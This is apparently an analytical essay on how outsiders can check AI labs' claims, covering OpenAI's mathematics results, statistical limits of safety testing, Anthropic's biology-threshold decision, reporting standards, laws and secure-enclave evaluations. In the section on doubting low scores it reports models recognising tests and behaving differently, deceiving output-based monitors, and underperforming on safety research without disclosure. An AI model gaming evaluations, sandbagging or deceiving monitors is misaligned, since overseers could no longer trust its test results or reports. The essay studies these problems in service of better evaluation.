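| An average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing | OpenAI's estimate |
| The model tried about 4,000 problems | OpenAI's count |

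The first row is well supported for the results with Lean proofs, but the results without them need more caution. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, a catalogue of the computer science results, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues". OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry papers, none of which had a Lean proof, because of a sign error. By 10 October it had also repaired 14 other papers, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

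Critics have mostly attacked the other three rows. The day after the release, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that OpenAI had not described its procedure, training methods or failure rate. Readers couldn't tell whether the model had written each proof in a single attempt or had kept revising it with Lean until a version passed. Marcus argued that the system might be a step towards general intelligence or might be good only at problems where a program can check the answer, and that the initial report gave almost no way to tell which. A month later, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) said that the company's lack of transparency was "still causing problems".

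Some of the material that OpenAI does publish about its methods is hard to use. Leech and colleagues object that OpenAI calls its compressed summaries "reasoning traces". In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen discusses a quantum computing proof that went further than one of his own papers. He presumed that the proof was correct because it came with a Lean version, but found the accompanying reasoning document "interesting but opaque". The document states the problem and then leaps to the key idea without explaining where the idea came from.

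The cost figures are also hard to interpret. In August OpenAI had released solutions to ten other problems. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company as saying the tokens needed "to find solutions to these problems" cost roughly $2,000. That could be the total for all ten, but Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, took it to mean less than $2,000 each. He also noted that OpenAI had not revealed how many problems it spent $2,000 on without solving them. People also helped the model write up the proofs.

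OpenAI says it is learning how to publish such results and has become more open with each release. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it says it consulted a group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and is working towards releasing the model. It published the ten summaries, the computing estimate and the number of problems attempted "to promote scientific transparency and openness". In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published later in October, it called its papers "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to study them.

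OpenAI did not follow all the advice it was given. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Математичні рішення OpenAI не відповідають галузевим стандартам* (Сизов, 2026), the Princeton group's first request was for labs to stop testing hard mathematical problems on their own models. OpenAI writes that it is important to continue this testing.

The count of 4,000 attempted problems addresses part of Marcus's complaint. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a success rate of about 9%, well below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. OpenAI considers only 63% of the 372 fully solved, with special cases solved in another 27%, so the rate for full solutions is about 6% (roughly 234 problems). These are still extraordinary results for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. But outsiders can't confirm the 4,000, because the Lean files would be the same if the model had tried 40,000 problems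 and solved only these 372.

OpenAI has disclosed this kind of selection before. First Proof, a little like CASP, was a set of research problems whose answers mathematicians had kept private. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* says that some of its answers were the best of a few attempts, "selected by human judgment", and that its process was not a properly controlled evaluation.

Mathematicians who want to use one of these theorems can ignore the critics' complaints. The complaints matter to people who want to predict what the model would do with a new problem, and the critics are right that OpenAI has published too little to make such predictions.

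### One success and many failures

A single success shows that a model has an ability. If it proves a theorem once, it can prove that theorem in at least one set-up, and earlier failures are evidence only about how reliable or expensive the ability is. A claim that a model can't do something is much broader, because it covers every prompt, tool and budget that anyone might use, and testers can try only some of them.

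A mathematical proof can cover cases that nobody has thought of. OpenAI's November result, for example, rules out every matrix multiplication method with an exponent below 9/4. This works because a short definition specifies what counts as a method. Nobody has a comparable definition for everything people might do with a language model.

An earlier result on matrix multiplication is a better comparison for safety tests. Before November, Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam had shown that 9/4 was the best exponent OpenAI's kind of argument could give. Maier explains that this result limited only one approach, and a different one might still have done better. A model's failure in a safety test is also evidence about only one approach, the testers' own, and it is weaker evidence because it rests on a limited number of attempts.

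Statistics can put a number on that last part. The earlier formula for repeated attempts also works in reverse. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task with probability p on each independent attempt fails 100 times in a row with probability (1 − p)^100. If that has happened, we can look for the largest p that would still make it reasonably likely, taking 5% as the cut-off:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

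The result is a 95% upper bound of about 3%. Statisticians call the shortcut for this the *rule of three*, which puts the upper bound at about 3/n after n failures and no successes. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

With an upper bound of 3%, someone who made 100 attempts could still have up to a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers would need 30,000 failures in a row to lower the bound to one in 10,000. If the true rate were one in 10,000, a million attempts by the public would still produce about 100 successes.

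The attempts also have to be independent, and in practice they often aren't. Suppose the testers ran ten tasks ten times each, the model failed every time, and repeating a task always gives the same result. The repeats then add no information, so the testers have only ten independent failures, which gives an upper bound of 26% on the model's success rate.

Even a correct calculation applies only to the elicitation the testers used, and the model might do more with a larger budget or better tools.

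### More reasons to doubt a low score

A lab that benefits from a low score on a dangerous ability is also less likely to find out that the score is wrong. If it exaggerates a model's mathematical ability, a faulty proof will fail in Lean, or customers will notice that the model disappoints them. If a lab finds that a model has crossed a danger threshold, it may need expensive safeguards or have to delay the release, so staff have little incentive to keep testing for the ability after a low score.

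In principle, an outsider could refute a lab's claim that its model can't do something dangerous by getting the model to do it once, just as one counterexample refutes a conjecture. (Seventy-eight of OpenAI's 372 results are counterexamples.) But most outsiders can only use the model with safeguards that block dangerous requests. Anyone who got past them and succeeded would have a working recipe for something harmful, which neither a responsible person nor a criminal would want to publish.

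Testers can't safely ask people to make a real weapon, so they use harmless substitutes, such as the stand-in virus in the trial by Hong and colleagues. They may also have to keep the instructions secret, whereas publishing a Lean statement endangers no one.

Safeguard scores are also hard to compare. Developers often report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that get past a model's safeguards. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis which found that differences in how researchers measure this rate often explain the results better than the quality of the attacks does. If one team counts an attack as successful when any of 50 versions works and another team tries each attack once, the second team's model will look safer even if the two models are identical.

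The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that models can recognise tests and behave differently in them. It concludes that reliable safety testing before release "has become harder to conduct". Vishwarupe and colleagues also cite an experiment in which models answered harmful requests deceptively and fooled every monitor that judged them by their output. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research tasks without disclosing it.

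This undermines the rule of three, which assumes that attempts in the test are typical of attempts in use. If a model recognises the test and holds back, 30,000 failures are no more informative than 100. Mathematics has no equivalent problem, because a model can't fake a valid proof, and if it holds back, it doesn't produce one.

### Anthropic's biology decision for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for it.

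Before the release, Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its second biology threshold, CB-2, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main evidence from the system card. Anthropic had teams use the model on one of two research scenarios, about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements, and graders scored the teams' reports.

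Some results were higher than before. The graders estimated that reproducing the reports without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

Other findings were reassuring. No report from this or earlier exercises had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing loosely relevant research or overestimating how new a small variation was. It concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging what was new and which technical details mattered.

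An outsider can check whether the conclusion fits these figures, and it does. The model makes experts several times faster, but its plans score 3 out of 10 for feasibility. That makes it a useful research assistant, and the published evidence doesn't suggest that it can guide someone through developing a new weapon. An outsider can also see that the figures are rising.

The figures themselves are harder to check. Fable's safeguards would hinder a repeat, so a university group would first need access to Mythos. It would then need suitable experts, comparable scenarios, and graders who scored feasibility as Anthropic's did. If its teams scored 5 out of 10, the cause could be better experts, more lenient graders, or a different task.

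The time savings are also estimates, because the quoted results include no control group that did the same work without the model. The 15 days are the graders' opinion, and the 16-hour answers are the participants' own. In the Hong trial, only the control group showed how much people could do without AI. If the graders underestimated what experts can do alone, the model helps less than the figures suggest.

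The feasibility scores could instead understate the model's ability. Teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to its products and tools and not necessarily to the model. With better tools, the same model might have produced better plans. A score of 3 out of 10 therefore reflects how Mythos 5.2 performed with those tools and teams in the time available.

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision and thinks there is only a small chance that this modest improvement has taken the model over the threshold. His agreement is some evidence for the decision, because he rejects another one in the same system card, about the risks from the model's autonomy. But he describes the process as collecting a lot of data and then going by "vibes", and he wants Anthropic to explain what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold. Without that explanation, a reader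 can't tell whether changing the decision would have taken a feasibility score of 4 or 8.

He also doubts that the method will give enough warning. Scores have risen a little with each model, and each time Anthropic can reasonably conclude that the rise wasn't enough. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' typical failures, and that the models' usefulness will then jump. If the solution is a better scaffold, or an expert who supplies the judgement the model lacks, the jump could come after release, in a model that has already passed.

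## What labs should have to report

Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's biology test of Claude Mythos 5.2, but they could judge it better if they knew what score would have put the model over the threshold. Several groups of researchers have listed such details for labs to publish. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on reporting, though labs can keep much of the detail private.

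### Three reporting formats

STREAM, the guidance cited earlier on human baselines, is the most demanding of three recent reporting formats. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it in 2025 with advice from 23 experts, some at AI companies. It has 28 criteria for reporting a test of a model's chemical or biological abilities. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

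Under one criterion, a lab must state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and whether it decided this before running the test. The sample answer concerns a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scored below 60% would be doing worse than beginners at something easier than real laboratory work, which would be strong evidence that it lacks expert skill. A higher score would be only weak evidence that it has the skill, and would call for more testing.

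Under STREAM, a lab can leave out hazardous details if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that body in its report. The lab can also black out the dangerous parts of an example question, as long as readers can still see how hard the task is.

EvalCards (Dhar and colleagues, November 2025) is a short summary of all the tests of one model, meant for general readers as well as specialists. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) describes a different project with a similar name, a public website that gathers results from many places and flags missing details. The site comes from the EvalEval Coalition, a research community of more than 500 people, whose rule is to leave a cell empty when a developer has published no score.

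| | STREAM | EvalCards | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Individual chemical and biological tests in a lab's report | All reported tests of one model | Published results for thousands of models |
| The test | Number of questions, an example, how the answers were graded | Benchmark and metric | Benchmark's purpose, scoring and known limitations |
| Settings | Exact model version, active safeguards, elicitation | Prompting method, languages, types of input and output | Temperature and output limit, plus the plan and limits for tests of agents |
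| Comparison | Human baseline, or a reason for having none | No separate field | Other organisations' scores for the same model |
| Safety decision | Results that would rule an ability in or out, and what would disprove the conclusion | Safety results and third-party risk assessments | Deliberately left out |

All three are voluntary. STREAM's main users so far seem to be researchers who grade labs' reports. Dhar and colleagues filled in sample EvalCards for three models themselves. The card for OLMo-2, a small open model, names a metric for all nine capability scores but not for its one safety score. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base has no safety results at all. EvalCards also adds a useful public procedure for challenging a result, with a named team and a timetable for replies.

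Evaluation Cards needs no effort from the labs, because software fills in most fields from public databases. That is an advantage, since Reuel and colleagues note that people have rarely adopted documentation they had to complete by hand. But software can collect only what someone has published, so it can't supply the threshold or the elicitation details that STREAM requires.

### What three lab reports left out

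In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three had helped write STREAM. The companies had published their reports before STREAM existed.

Of the 23 criteria counted, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met by any report, and seven were met by none. No report included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a description of what result would have disproved its conclusion. Within a single report, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of o3 and 8 of 22 for another.

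Some omissions could change a reader's view of the risk. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison favors Gemini on one test because the experts took a harder version, but it is still far more informative than Gemini scores alone.

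OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which each question had one correct choice. SecureBio, which made the test, later ran both models on a version where they had to find every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which version it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended one. Even so, someone reading OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology, when the easier version could probably no longer distinguish the two models.

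Each report included some details that the others lacked, so labs could improve by copying one another. A group of government institutes gives similar advice in the Government of Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, such as specifying the configuration tested and reporting the uncertainty, but neither document is binding on labs.

### The GPT-5 audit

In June 2026 the Evaluation Cards website held 213 published results for GPT-5. For 202 of them (95%), its records lacked the temperature, the output limit or both. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of each word. The output limit is the most text the model may produce, and a model that reaches it halfway through a long calculation may be cut off before it gives an answer.

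Outside testers often leave out the settings too, as the labs do. OpenAI reported only 27 of the 213 results, so even if it left the settings out of all 27, other organisations left them out of at least 175 of the 202 results that lacked them.

Labs do seem to report fewer of these basic settings than outsiders, though. Reuel and colleagues found 180 cases in which a developer and an outsider had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. The outsiders supplied 16.6% of the settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

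Three organisations reported GPT-5 scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Different settings are a likely cause, but readers can't confirm that without knowing the settings. Labs' own tables have similar problems. According to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a table of SWE-bench Verified scores in which only two models' figures are comparable.

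The audit also has weaknesses. A setting could appear in an original report but be missing from the databases the website draws on. Temperature is an awkward requirement for reasoning models, since some companies don't let users set it. And the software has to recognise when two names refer to the same model or benchmark. In samples of 200, it was right about 98% of model names but only 77% of benchmark names, so some apparent disagreements may come from comparing different tests. One of the paper's examples is Llama 3.2, which scored 20.9% in one organisation's test and 61.8% in another's. The two organisations may have tested different sizes of the model.

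A bigger problem is that there is usually no second result to compare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a result.

### Public, controlled and restricted evidence

Knowing the sampling temperature would help someone rerun a mathematics test, but it would do little for a reader who can't see the test questions and wants to know whether a model is too dangerous to release. The tiered scheme that Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed in May 2026 covers claims about whether a model is safe to release when they appear in papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

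Authors would list every safety claim in the paper and the evidence needed to check it. They would also state which checkpoint they tested, whether they tested it offline or in real use, which tools and safeguards were active, and what remained uncertain. Each claim would then go into one of three tiers.

| Tier | Who can examine the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
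| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors, while the public gets a summary and the reasons for any redactions | A strong conclusion, with qualifications |
| Restricted | Nobody outside the lab | Background only |

The third row is the earlier rule that evidence can't support a release decision if no outsider can review it. Reviewers would check the choice of tier, so that authors couldn't call evidence restricted just to avoid the work of sharing it.

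Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate this with an invented paper about a model called Frontier-7B. The main claim is that the model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 secret prompts. A panel examines the prompts, grading instructions and individual scores, and finds the claim "adequately supported within the stated scope". It adds three caveats: the AI grader disagreed with the majority of human graders on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, the model was run without a scaffold, and nobody checked whether it could detect that it was being tested.

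A public statement like this would be a large improvement on current practice. But the invented panel is too lenient. If the grader is wrong about 8% of the 2,400 prompts, that makes about 190 wrong verdicts, which could matter a great deal if a few dangerous answers are enough to cross the threshold. A test without a scaffold is also poor evidence about a model that customers will use as an agent. Readers of the full statement would see these problems, but a company could quote the words "adequately supported" and leave out the rest. (The example has a slip of its own. In it, safety training "reduces" the share of harmful requests refused from 71% to 94%.)

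### Five objections

Vishwarupe and colleagues answer five objections, and some of the answers are better than others.

On secrecy, they point out that the controlled tier doesn't involve public release, and that medical ethics boards and reviewers of classified research already handle sensitive material. This is convincing for most evidence, but a test too dangerous to show even to a panel is a harder case. A lab might have excellent evidence from such a test and still be unable to rely on it. This problem should be small in practice, because the proposed reviewers include national AI institutes, some of which already test for such dangers.

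They also have a reasonable answer to the complaint that a repeatable test may not resemble real use. Authors would have to state how the two differ and explicitly limit any claim about real use that rests on an offline test. This wouldn't show how the model behaves after release, but it would stop authors from implying that they know.

Labs can make their safety claims in system cards instead of conference papers. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that labs want the legitimacy of peer review, and that several major training methods appeared at or around NeurIPS. This is their weakest answer, because those papers described methods and did not argue that a particular model was safe to release. Vishwarupe and colleagues' main example, Claude Mythos Preview, concerns documents that Anthropic published itself.

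A related objection is that strict rules would drive companies away from peer review. The reply is that a lab's inability to satisfy even a confidential panel "is information about the claim". That is true if the lab submits the paper and then refuses to show its evidence, but a lab that never submits doesn't have to explain why.

The last objection is that reviewers might leak secrets or grow too close to the labs. The proposal would limit panel members to three-year terms, exclude anyone who had co-written a paper with the authors in the past five years, and log every use of the material. These precautions are sensible, but they shrink an already small pool of qualified people. Each paper would take 40 to 60 hours of panel time, and the pilot would accept at most five papers per conference cycle. Twelve companies have safety frameworks and some release several models a year, so a panel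 with that capacity could not review all their system cards even if the companies agreed to it.

### One safety claim, item by item

The table shows what such lists would add, using as an example Anthropic's judgement that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's CB-2 threshold. It compares what an outsider would need to check that judgement with the evidence Mowshowitz quoted from the November 2026 system card.

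| What a stranger would need | Given? | Details |
|---|---|---|
| The dangerous ability in question | Yes | Help with novel chemical or biological weapons |
| The tasks | Partly | The topics of two research scenarios |
| The number of participants | Yes | 16 in each scenario |
| The results | Yes | Estimates of time saved, and feasibility scores of at most 3 out of 10 |
| Problems that may have lowered the scores | Partly | Trouble with Anthropic's products and tools |
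| A comparison with people working without the model | No | Estimates by graders and participants instead |
| The result that would have changed the decision | No | Mowshowitz asked Anthropic to explain this |

Ideally, Anthropic would fill in the last row before the next test, as in STREAM's 60% example, so that it couldn't change the threshold after seeing the score. Adding the missing comparison would take more work because it would require a control group.

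The tasks are the only item here that Anthropic may have good reason to withhold. Under the tiered scheme, it could show the tasks and the grading instructions to a qualified outsider and publish that person's verdict.

STREAM would not strictly apply to this exercise, because its first version covers benchmarks and not studies of people working with a model. That is a serious gap, since Anthropic relied on such a study for its decision. Still, McCaslin and colleagues expect many of STREAM's criteria to be useful for these studies, and they offer some preliminary advice on them.

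### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the main legal duties come from the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's Act by signing its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that don't sign have to meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
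|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting evaluations | Send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model that poses systemic risk | Publish a safety framework, and a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model | Similar to California's |
| Involving outsiders | Use independent evaluators, with exceptions | Disclose how far outside evaluators took part | No duty to have outsiders test the model |
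| Maximum fine | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Timing | The Commission has been able to fine companies since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

The EU code goes furthest in requiring outside testing, but a company can skip it if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The second exception may matter a lot because few people can do the work. The public also gets much less information than the regulator, since companies have to publish summaries of their model reports only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

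California's law makes more information public, though in less depth. A company must summarise its risk assessments and their results, but it doesn't have to publish the questions, the elicitation methods or the score that would have changed its decision. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security if it describes and justifies the redactions. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that.

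We can't yet learn much from enforcement about how strict these rules will be. New York's law has not taken effect, and the European Commission has had the power to fine for only four months. In California, a company can be fined for breaking its own safety framework, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation.

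### What companies promise in their safety frameworks

That uncertainty makes the wording of the frameworks important. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the risk management organisation SaferAI graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall grade, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

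One criterion was whether outsiders would replicate the company's evaluations. Anthropic got 50% and OpenAI 25%, the two highest grades. These grades are for written promises, not for the share of tests that outsiders repeated. Both companies had left themselves free to decide whether to involve outsiders at all. No company got more than 25% on a separate criterion, whether outsiders would review the testing procedures or contribute to them.

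None of the 12 companies had promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, so all scored zero on that criterion. A company could therefore invite outsiders to repeat a test and still stop them from publishing an unwelcome result without breaking its framework.

The grades are based on companies' documents, and a company may do more than it has promised in writing. Some of the scoring also required judgement, though Stelling and colleagues published their reasons for every grade. Anthropic has since revised its policy, so its 2025 grade may not apply to the current version.

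The grades do show a weakness in laws that rely on these frameworks. SB 53 specifies topics a framework must cover but leaves most of the commitments to the company. If breaking a promise can lead to a fine, companies have a reason to promise less, for example by saying they "may consider" outside replication rather than promising it for every major test. Lawmakers could reduce that incentive by setting minimum requirements, such as disclosing in advance which score would trigger safeguards.

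Stricter commitments also look achievable. A company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 companies would have scored 54%, three times the median.

### Can AI do the checking?

Even if few people would ever read all this material, as labs might object, AI may be making it practical to check at least the code and data. Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, built an AI-assisted system that retrieves a paper's files, runs the code and compares the output with the published results. In the first version of their study, the system succeeded on 87% of 92 social science papers, and on all of those whose data and code were accessible.

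The perfect score is less surprising than it sounds, because people had already verified by hand that 67 of the 92 papers contained reproducible results. It is still good evidence that a machine can take over rerunning them. The remaining failures came from missing material, and rules that require authors to share it seem to help. Brodeur et al. (2026) reproduced more than 85% of the claims in a set of papers from journals with data and code sharing requirements. When they varied the analysis, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant and kept the same sign.

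Finding a mistake is harder than rerunning code. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well AI models find errors in economics papers that evaluate government policies. It measured *recall*, the share of known errors that a model detects. Eighteen months before the September 2026 study, the first reasoning models had a recall of about 30%. The best models reached about 83% by February 2026, and Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99% in July. The lowest cost of achieving 50% recall fell by a factor of about 90 in a year.

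The 99% recall was measured on papers with a single error each, and recall fell when papers had several. This matters especially for AI-written research, since many of the 135 papers that Lee and colleagues examined had more than one defect. The models' stated confidence was also too unreliable for deciding when a person could safely skip the review. The test covered only the kinds of error in the researchers' own classification, so a model could score 99% and still miss other kinds.

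Recall also doesn't measure false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of 1,000 papers contain an error. A checker with 99% recall finds 99 of them, but if it also flags a tenth of the 900 sound papers, it raises 90 false alarms. Someone then has to read 189 papers to find the 99 with errors. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott studied false alarms, but with an earlier model, Codex 5.5, so their results don't show how often the model with 99% recall raises them.

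Results from other kinds of research are more mixed. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of the field, describes automated checkers that, when given the execution logs, caught nearly all deliberately introduced failures in running code. They caught fewer mismatches between a paper and its code, the most common defect in the papers Lee and colleagues studied. In another study in the survey, AI agents reviewing student projects reliably found technical problems but missed problems of interpretation.

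Alexis Akira Toda gave several AI models four published papers in economic theory, each with a known error. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026), none found a true error without substantial human guidance. The test predates the July 2026 models, and four papers is a very small sample. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) reports that teams of people using AI were no better than people alone at checking whether social science results could be reproduced. Models have improved so quickly that this may no longer hold.

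The case for labs to release more about their evaluations is stronger now than it was a year ago. If a lab published the logs and code of a programming test, a small university group could probably have a model recalculate the score, look for broken tools and compare every number in the system card with the run it came from. Two years ago that might have taken weeks of skilled work. For a dangerous-capability test, a model could check that the feasibility scores added up, but someone would still have to decide whether the scenarios resembled the work of making a weapon and whether a score of 3 out of 10 was low enough.

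## Testing a secret model with secret questions

Better reporting doesn't help with a private benchmark, which loses its value once the lab has seen the questions. There are two ways to test a closed model on such a benchmark. Sending the questions through the company's service gives the company a readable copy, which risks contamination. Running the model on the evaluator's own machines keeps the questions secret, but the company has to hand over the weights, which the evaluator could lose or leak. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark.

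Evaluators have usually handed over their questions under a contract in which the lab promises not to keep them, but they can't confirm that the lab has complied. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), argue that both sides need protection and that existing methods are particularly bad at protecting the evaluator. The leaks that Trask and colleagues cite concern benchmarks in general, so they aren't evidence that labs have broken such contracts.

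In August 2026 Google DeepMind tried a third way with two evaluators, the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and the Singapore AI Safety Institute. Both sides put their secrets into a sealed part of a computer and got back only what they had agreed to release.

### How a secure enclave works

A computer's owner can normally read everything in its memory. A *secure enclave* is a part of a computer whose contents the owner can't read. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. No software can read that key, so a cloud company that inspected the memory would find only scrambled data.

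Encryption isn't enough, because the program inside the enclave could still send the data to someone else. Before sending anything, an outsider needs to know which program is running. *Remote attestation* is a way to find out:

1. When the manufacturer makes the chip, it builds in secret numbers from which the chip derives a signing key. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate that lets anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
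2. As the enclave starts, each layer of software takes a *hash* of the next layer before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing one character of the file changes the hash.
3. The outsider sends a random number. The enclave returns a signed report with the hashes and that number, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The outsider compares the hashes with those of the expected software and sends the data only if they all match.

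The last step depends on knowing which hashes to expect. Ideally the source code is public, and anyone who turns it into a working program gets an identical file and therefore the same hash. Programmers call this a *reproducible build*. Without one, an outsider can tell that the enclave is running some fixed software, but not that the software came from the published code.

Suppose two colleagues want to know who earns more without revealing their salaries. One of them starts an enclave with a short public program that takes two numbers, outputs whose is larger and deletes both. Each colleague reads the program, checks the attestation and enters a salary, so neither has to trust the other.

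An AI evaluation is harder because parts of the program are secret too. Google doesn't want AVERI to read all the code that runs Gemini, but hidden code might copy AVERI's questions and send them to Google. Trask and colleagues propose blacking out the secret parts and restricting what they can do. Running a language model mostly takes basic operations, such as adding tables of numbers, that can't send anything over a network. Software confirms that the blacked-out code uses only operations from an approved list. AVERI would then know that the hidden code can't leak its questions, even without seeing what the code calculates.

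### The August 2026 pilot

Google announced the pilot on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The table combines that account with those of Trask and colleagues and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined, a non-profit, makes PySyft, the software that managed the exchange.

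| | Supplied | Could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the code to run it | The prompts and the model's answers |
| AVERI | Unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the industry group MLCommons | The weights |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Its own prompts, designed to draw out harmful content in Singapore's context | The weights |

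The AVERI test ran in Google's cloud, on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, both with enclave features. Either side can start and pay for the enclave, but the only special power this gives it is to switch the enclave off. Each side can upload a mock version of its material so the other can write code that works with it. The enclave runs code only after both sides approve it. In this test, the parties approved the code before the encrypted prompts and weights entered the enclave, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

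AVERI's prompts covered dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. They came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. In the general design, only summary figures leave the enclave, but in this test AVERI received the model's answers, encrypted so that only it could read them, and its staff graded them.

The joint technical report doesn't include Gemini's results, the number of prompts, the running time or the cost, and it gives two different version numbers for AILuminate. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit anyone from publishing unofficial results, which might explain the missing AVERI score but not the missing cost. The only performance figure, a slowdown of less than 5%, comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article and not from the pilot. The report is good evidence that the three organisations managed to run such tests, but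 it contains almost nothing about whether Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is safe.

### How far it scales

An earlier trial did record its timing. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how OpenMined worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute in 2024. Neither side risked any secrets, because GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture.

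Agreeing on the evaluation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the material, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4% of the total. People spent the rest proposing, reviewing and approving the code. Two years later, Trask and colleagues still consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck, ahead of computing.

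The 2026 pilot went much further, since it protected weights and questions that their owners wanted to keep secret. But its participants call the model "frontier-class", which is generous. Flash-Lite is a line of small, cheap Gemini models. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates this model's preview to 14 months before the announcement, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* shows that Google had released two newer generations by July 2026.

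The whole model ran on a machine with a single GPU, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter would need 2,000 gigabytes, or 25 such GPUs, for the weights alone. The enclave would then have to cover many connected machines. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between machines could reveal something about the model, even if nobody could read them.

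### How much trust still rests on Google

An ordinary enclave keeps a customer's secrets safe unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude against the customer, or someone finds a flaw in the chip. Researchers have found such flaws before, including ways to infer secrets from a chip's behaviour. In this pilot, Google both ran the cloud and owned the model, so AVERI relied on Intel and NVIDIA to hide its questions from Google while they were on Google's computers.

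It was relying on Google too, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge in describing three weaknesses.

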